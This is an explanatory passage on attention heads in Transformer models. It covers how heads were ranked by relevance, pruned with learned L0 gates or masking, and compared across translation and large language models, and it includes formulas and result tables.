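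The 2019 models had learned syntactic heads and may still have depended on them. Raganato and colleagues trained their models with fixed patterns from the beginning, so the rest of the network could learn to do without such heads.

Raganato and colleagues mention two roles beyond these three, both of which Correia and colleagues had reported in 2019. Some heads spread their attention over the pieces of a split word, and others point to the question mark at the end of a sentence.

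### Tracing predictions back to the source

In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita and colleagues extended their use of LRP from heads to individual input words, including the words of the translation so far. If the relevance of all these words adds up to 1, the source words' share shows how much the prediction depends on the source. For the first word of a translation, this share is always 1 because no translated words come before it.

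They also changed the rule for dividing relevance. Under the 2019 rule, two heads that add 5 and −1 to a score of 4 would have relevances of 5 and −1, which are hard to read as shares. The new rule counts only positive contributions, so the heads get 4 and 0. They had also tried counting negative contributions, but the results did not look reasonable to them. The rule does not fit operations such as the softmax, so they used a linear approximation for those.

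The source contributed less as the translation grew longer. The end-of-sentence marker contributed far more than any other source word. The group suggested that the model may use the marker to track how far away the end is, or the tone of the whole sentence. Some heads may therefore be useful because they attend to the marker, so it is less clear that the 2019 paper was right to leave it out of its measurements.

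The group used the method partly to study hallucinations, which are fluent translations that have little to do with the source. A common explanation is that the model relies too much on what it has already generated. The group replaced the beginning of the translation with words from an unrelated sentence and measured how much the source contributed to the words that followed. This contribution fell sharply, even when only one word was wrong.

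Sennrich and Chaojun Wang argued in 2020 that this over-reliance comes from exposure bias. During training the model continues only correct translations, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. They found that minimum risk training, in which the model learns from whole translations of its own, reduced hallucinations, but they did not measure the over-reliance. The LRP results fit their explanation. When given unrelated beginnings, the model with minimum risk training drew more on the source than any of the others. Replacing 10% of the target words at random during training had a similar but smaller effect. The experiment measured contributions and did not count hallucinations, so it supports the explanation but does not test whether a low source contribution can detect a bad translation.

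### Induction heads and retrieval heads

Later research found specialized heads in language models too. The best known are induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, the head attends to the earlier "Curie" and makes it more likely as the next word.

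An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer. The earlier head copies information from each word to the one after it, so the position of "Curie" records that "Marie" came before. The induction head can then search for positions that follow "Marie". Olsson and colleagues found that removing induction heads from small models made the models much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. Their evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

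The first head of the pair attends to the previous word, which the 2019 paper called positional attention. In a replication at Redwood Research, a fixed rule could replace this head, much as in the translation experiments. Always attending to the previous word recovered 99% of what the model lost without the head. A simple rule for the induction head recovered about 65%.

Olsson and colleagues describe heads that attend to the previous word as widely accepted from earlier studies, but their approach came from a mathematical analysis of small language models they had already published. Their work on induction heads therefore shares a component with the 2019 paper but has a different origin, unlike the fixed-pattern experiments, which built directly on the roles from that paper.

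Retrieval heads, which find relevant passages far back in a long text, are less directly connected to Sennrich and Voita's research. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, trace them to the work on induction heads. They put the same short passage at the beginning and end of a long document and measured how much attention each head of a language model directed from the second copy to the first. They let the 15% of heads with the highest scores keep access to the whole text and limited the others to the most recent 8,192 tokens and the first four.

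After about 600 steps of further training, accuracy stayed close to that of the original model. With most heads limited in this way, the model processed a prompt of one million tokens up to 9.36 times as fast. While it generated its answer, the heads with full access also skipped irrelevant tokens, which made generation about twice as fast. Zhou and colleagues chose the heads by their attention weights alone, but the altered model's accuracy is separate evidence that most heads don't need distant text, at least after some further training.

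## How many attention heads can be removed, and what does that prove?

Relevance scores rank a model's heads, but they don't measure how well the model would translate without the low-ranking ones. To find out, Voita and colleagues removed heads from their English–Russian models. The 48 encoder heads have 2^48 subsets (about 281 trillion), too many to test individually, so they made the choice of heads part of the training.

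### A gate on every head

The method multiplies each head's output by a number, its gate $g_i$, before the layer combines the heads:

$$\text{MultiHead}(Q,K,V)=\text{Concat}(g_1\cdot\text{head}_1,\dots,g_8\cdot\text{head}_8)\,W^{O}$$

A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. These gates do not depend on the input, whereas the 2018 model computes a new gate for every word. The method therefore has to keep or remove a head for all sentences, even if the head is useful in only a few.

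Training should keep the translations good with as few open gates as possible. The number of non-zero gates is called their L0 norm. A network learns from gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. The L0 norm provides no useful gradient because it drops only when a gate reaches exactly 0, so lowering a gate from 0.8 to 0.01 doesn't change it. A penalty on the size of the gates would have a gradient, but it would also shrink the gates of useful heads.

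The solution comes from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, who tested it on image classifiers. They made each gate random and trained the probability that it is open, which can change smoothly. Each gate has one learned number, $\log\alpha$. For every batch of training examples, the method draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

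$$s=\sigma\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\log\alpha}{\beta}\right),\qquad \bar{s}=s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma,\qquad g=\min(1,\max(0,\bar{s}))$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The first step gives a number strictly between 0 and 1. The second stretches this range so that it runs from $\gamma$ to $\zeta$, which Louizos and colleagues set to −0.1 and 1.1, with $\beta=2/3$. The third turns everything below 0 into exactly 0 and everything above 1 into exactly 1. The result is the Hard Concrete distribution, in which a gate has a real chance of being exactly 0 or exactly 1. (The 2019 paper misprints the interval that collapses to 0 as (−ε, 1]. It should be (−ε, 0].)

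When a gate has $\log\alpha=0$ and $u$ is 0.1, $s$ is 0.036, which stretches to −0.057, so the gate is 0. If $u$ is 0.5, the gate is 0.5. If $u$ is 0.9, $s$ is 0.964, which stretches to 1.057, so the gate is 1. All the randomness is in $u$, so for each draw the gate is an ordinary function of $\log\alpha$, and training can adjust $\log\alpha$ by gradients.

The probability that a gate is open, meaning not exactly 0, has a simple formula:

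$$P(g\neq 0)=\sigma\left(\log\alpha-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

With the constants above, the probability that a gate is open is $\sigma(\log\alpha+1.60)$, which is 83% for the gate in the example. If training lowers $\log\alpha$ to −3, the probability falls to 20%, and at −6 it is about 1%.

The complete training objective adds up these probabilities for all the heads:

$$L=L_{\text{xent}}+\lambda\sum_i\bigl(1-P(g_i=0)\bigr)$$

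The first term, the cross-entropy, is the usual translation loss, which is high when the model gives the correct words a low probability. The sum is the expected number of open gates, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Roughly, a gate closes if removing its head would raise the cross-entropy by less than λ, so a higher λ produces a model with fewer heads.

Voita and colleagues added the gates to a fully trained model and continued training. The gates ended up either almost always open or almost always closed, so the group could set each one to 0 or 1 and use the result as an ordinary Transformer with fewer heads. The method is inconvenient in that λ controls the number of heads only indirectly. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2021) lets the user set the exact number, with results comparable to or better than those of earlier methods.

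### How few heads were enough

In the first experiments, only the encoder heads had gates. The group froze the decoder so that it could not compensate for the removed heads. On the WMT data, a model with 10 of its 48 encoder heads scored within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On subtitles, a model with only 4 encoder heads lost 0.25 BLEU. Because the encoder has six layers, at least two layers of the 4-head model had no attention left and could only process each word separately.

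The subtitle model with 17 encoder heads still had heads for every role the group had identified. With fewer heads, some roles moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track syntactic relations as well. This supports the ranking from LRP, but it also suggests that the roles matter more than which heads perform them. The paper does not compare these results with models retrained the same way after random heads were removed, so it's unclear how much the choice of heads mattered.

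The group then put gates on all 144 heads and trained the decoder too. For comparison, they trained models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned models.

| Data | Encoder heads | Decoder heads | Decoder-encoder heads | Total | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 48 | 48 | 48 | 144 | 29.6 (full model) | |
| WMT | 14 | 31 | 30 | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
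| WMT | 12 | 21 | 25 | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| WMT | 8 | 13 | 15 | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| WMT | 5 | 9 | 12 | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Subtitles | 48 | 48 | 48 | 144 | 32.4 (full model) | |
| Subtitles | 27 | 31 | 46 | 104 | 32.24 | 32.23 |
| Subtitles | 13 | 17 | 31 | 61 | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| Subtitles | 6 | 9 | 13 | 28 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

Pruning removed encoder heads first and decoder-encoder heads last, which makes sense because the decoder has no other access to the source. The WMT model with 75 heads left translated as well as the full model, and it had lost 71% of its encoder heads but only 35% to 38% of each of the other two types. The importance of decoder self-attention heads depended on the data. On WMT, where sentences average 24 tokens, they were almost as hard to remove as decoder-encoder heads, but on subtitles, where sentences average 8 tokens, they were only slightly harder to remove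 than encoder heads.

In the decoder, the self-attention heads that remained after pruning were mostly in the lower layers, and the remaining decoder-encoder heads were mostly in the higher ones. The group took this as a sign that the lower layers mainly model the target language and the higher ones mainly use information from the source sentence.

### Why not start with fewer heads?

The models trained from scratch nearly always did worse than the pruned ones, by about half a point when few heads were left. Voita and colleagues suggested that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with only a few of them. If so, a model needs more heads to learn to translate than it needs afterwards. The fixed-pattern experiments by Raganato and colleagues are consistent with this, since models that started with one learned head in each encoder layer also did worse than those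 with eight.

The pruned models probably also trained for longer, since pruning began with a finished model, and the paper does not separate the effect of longer training from that of starting with more heads. But the number of heads at the start can't be the whole explanation. In preliminary experiments, the group trained models from scratch with all their heads and the penalty in place, and these scored 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU lower than models first trained without the penalty. The timing of the pruning therefore seems to matter too.

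### Removing heads without retraining

At about the same time, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads by setting their output to zero, without retraining the model. They used a larger English–French Transformer with 16 heads in each attention layer. When they removed each of the 96 encoder heads on its own, only 8 removals made a statistically significant difference, and 4 of those improved the translations. The largest loss was 0.53 BLEU, from a score of 36.05.

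They then masked all the heads in a layer except the best one. In most layers this barely lowered the model's score, but in the last layer of decoder-encoder attention it lowered the score by 13.56 points. When they chose the best head on one test set and measured the effect on another, half of the 18 attention layers still showed no significant change.

To remove heads across the whole model, they ranked them by how sensitive the loss was to each one:

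$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

Here $\xi_h$ is a mask that is 1 when head $h$ is on and 0 when it is off. The absolute value prevents a head's helpful effects on some sentences from canceling out its harmful effects on others. They could remove up to about 20% of the translation model's heads, starting with the lowest-ranked, without harming performance, which dropped sharply beyond that point. In BERT, a language model they had tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the limit was about 40%.

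Nearly any head can be removed alone with little effect, but removing several together may do more damage. For example, if two heads both attend to the previous word, masking either one does little because the other still supplies information from that word, but masking both removes it.

Michel and colleagues also repeated the experiment while training a smaller German–English model. In the first two epochs, or passes through the training data, the score fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so the heads were about equally important. From the tenth epoch on, the model kept 85% to 90% of its score after losing up to 40% of its heads. Most of the difference in importance between heads therefore develops early in training, after the first two epochs.

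### What the original model used

The two papers' results differ most clearly on the encoder. When Michel and colleagues masked 80% of the encoder heads, BLEU fell from 36 to about 30. When Voita and colleagues removed 79% of theirs, the WMT model lost only 0.15 BLEU. The models and languages were different, and gating may have been a better way to select heads than the sensitivity ranking. But the main reason is probably that training could adjust the remaining heads and the encoder's feed-forward networks in Voita and colleagues' model while the gates closed. Some roles moved to other heads, which shows that the model did adapt to some extent.

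Pruning with retraining shows which heads a model can do without, but the original model may still have used them. Another head may have learned a removed head's function during retraining. Masking a head without retraining stays closer to the original model but can exaggerate the head's importance. The later layers have never received input with that head missing, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information.

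Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, combined learned gates with a frozen model. They fitted gates for the heads of four Llama 3 language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and changed nothing else. They fitted the gates once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. If a gate stays open despite the push to close it, the head helps with the task. If it stays closed despite the push to open it, the head interferes. If the gate simply follows the push, the head is irrelevant, and its score for irrelevance is

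$$G^{+}\times(1-G^{-})$$

where $G^{+}$ is the gate after the push towards 1 and $G^{-}$ the gate after the push towards 0. A head with gates of 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

On questions about syntax and common sense, 63% and 65% of the heads had an irrelevance score of at least 0.5, compared with only 39% in mathematics. But the results for single heads varied with the random seed. Over ten runs with different seeds, 84% of the heads helped or interfered at least once. In the syntax task, only 0.7% to 1.5% of a model's heads helped in every run, while in mathematics 18% to 38% did.

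Nam and colleagues concluded that the models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. It is therefore risky to assume that the heads left after a single pruning run are *the* important ones. This is less of a concern for the 2019 paper, because LRP had ranked the specialized heads highly before any pruning. Still, the Llama result is a good reason to prune translation models again with different seeds.

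### Why models have heads to spare

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, studied surplus heads in a model simple enough for mathematical analysis. A single attention layer has to find the one informative token in a sequence of noise. The signal in this token combines several hidden features, and the layer averages its heads' outputs. Early in training, the heads move together towards the average signal. Later they diverge and pick up the other features, the strongest first.

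The researchers could remove heads from the trained layer without much loss until about as many heads remained as there were features. With eight heads and four features, about four had to stay. This is an experimental result from the simplified model, not a theorem. It also can't explain why the WMT model needed about ten encoder heads, because nobody knows how many features translation involves.

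Surplus heads did some harm in this model. A head that doesn't match the signal still has to attend to something, so it adds noise to the average. Sagitova and colleagues tried two variants of the softmax that let a head contribute almost nothing. Models with either variant made fewer errors than the one with the standard softmax, but their performance dropped more when the researchers removed needed heads.

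Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, explains why many heads can help even if each word needs to attend to only one other. A model has far more words than entries in its vectors, so the vectors overlap, and a head that has to match many different pairs of words will confuse some of them. Dividing the same number of query and key entries among more, smaller heads leaves fewer pairs for each head and reduces the confusion. To recover $m'$ relations among $m$ items with vectors of $d$ entries, the keys of all the heads together need a number of entries that grows at least in proportion to

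$$\frac{m'}{d}\log\frac{m^2}{m'}$$

According to this theory, heads can be removed when a model has more capacity than its task requires. Adler points out that the 2019 pruning results are consistent with it, but the theory covers a single layer, and the experiments testing it did not include pruned translation models.

### Attention sinks and shared keys

In large language models, many of the removable heads direct most of their attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. This is probably because attending to a marker does no harm when a head has nothing to contribute, as Voita and colleagues proposed in 2018 to explain attention to sentence markers. These heads concentrate on a single token, so they would rank high in confidence if the measure counted the marker.

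In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) scored each head by the average attention it gave to the first token and removed those with the highest scores, without retraining. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.8% to 64.1% for the language model Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% for Qwen3-4B. But on grade-school math problems, where the models have to write out a solution, accuracy fell from 39.2% to 26.3% for Gemma and from 86.1% to 31.7% for Qwen. So at least some of these heads mattered for abilities that the multiple-choice tests hardly measured. The same could be true of translation, where an error such as a wrong pronoun may barely change the BLEU score.

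The pattern is also less reliable in early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, some early heads had high scores, and removing one sometimes lowered accuracy. Sok and colleagues add that their measure depends on the standard softmax and might not work in a model that can direct unused attention elsewhere.

Many current language models also share keys and values between heads. A model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text, and sharing them between query heads saves memory. Removing one query head frees none of this memory, because the other heads still need the same keys and values. In *Prune, Update and Trim*, Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026) therefore removed shared keys and values together with all the query heads that use them. They believed their method was the first to prune heads in such models, though Sok and colleagues also did so by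 removing individual query heads.

They also removed parts of the feed-forward networks and recalculated their remaining weights to compensate. Removing half of the model's parameters this way raised the perplexity of Qwen3-14B on Wikipedia text from 8.6 to 18.2 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better). An earlier method that removes whole attention layers raised it to 23.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the earlier method did better, with a perplexity of 34.8 against 39.3. Because the new method also prunes the feed-forward networks differently, these figures don't show how much removing groups of heads instead of whole layers helps.
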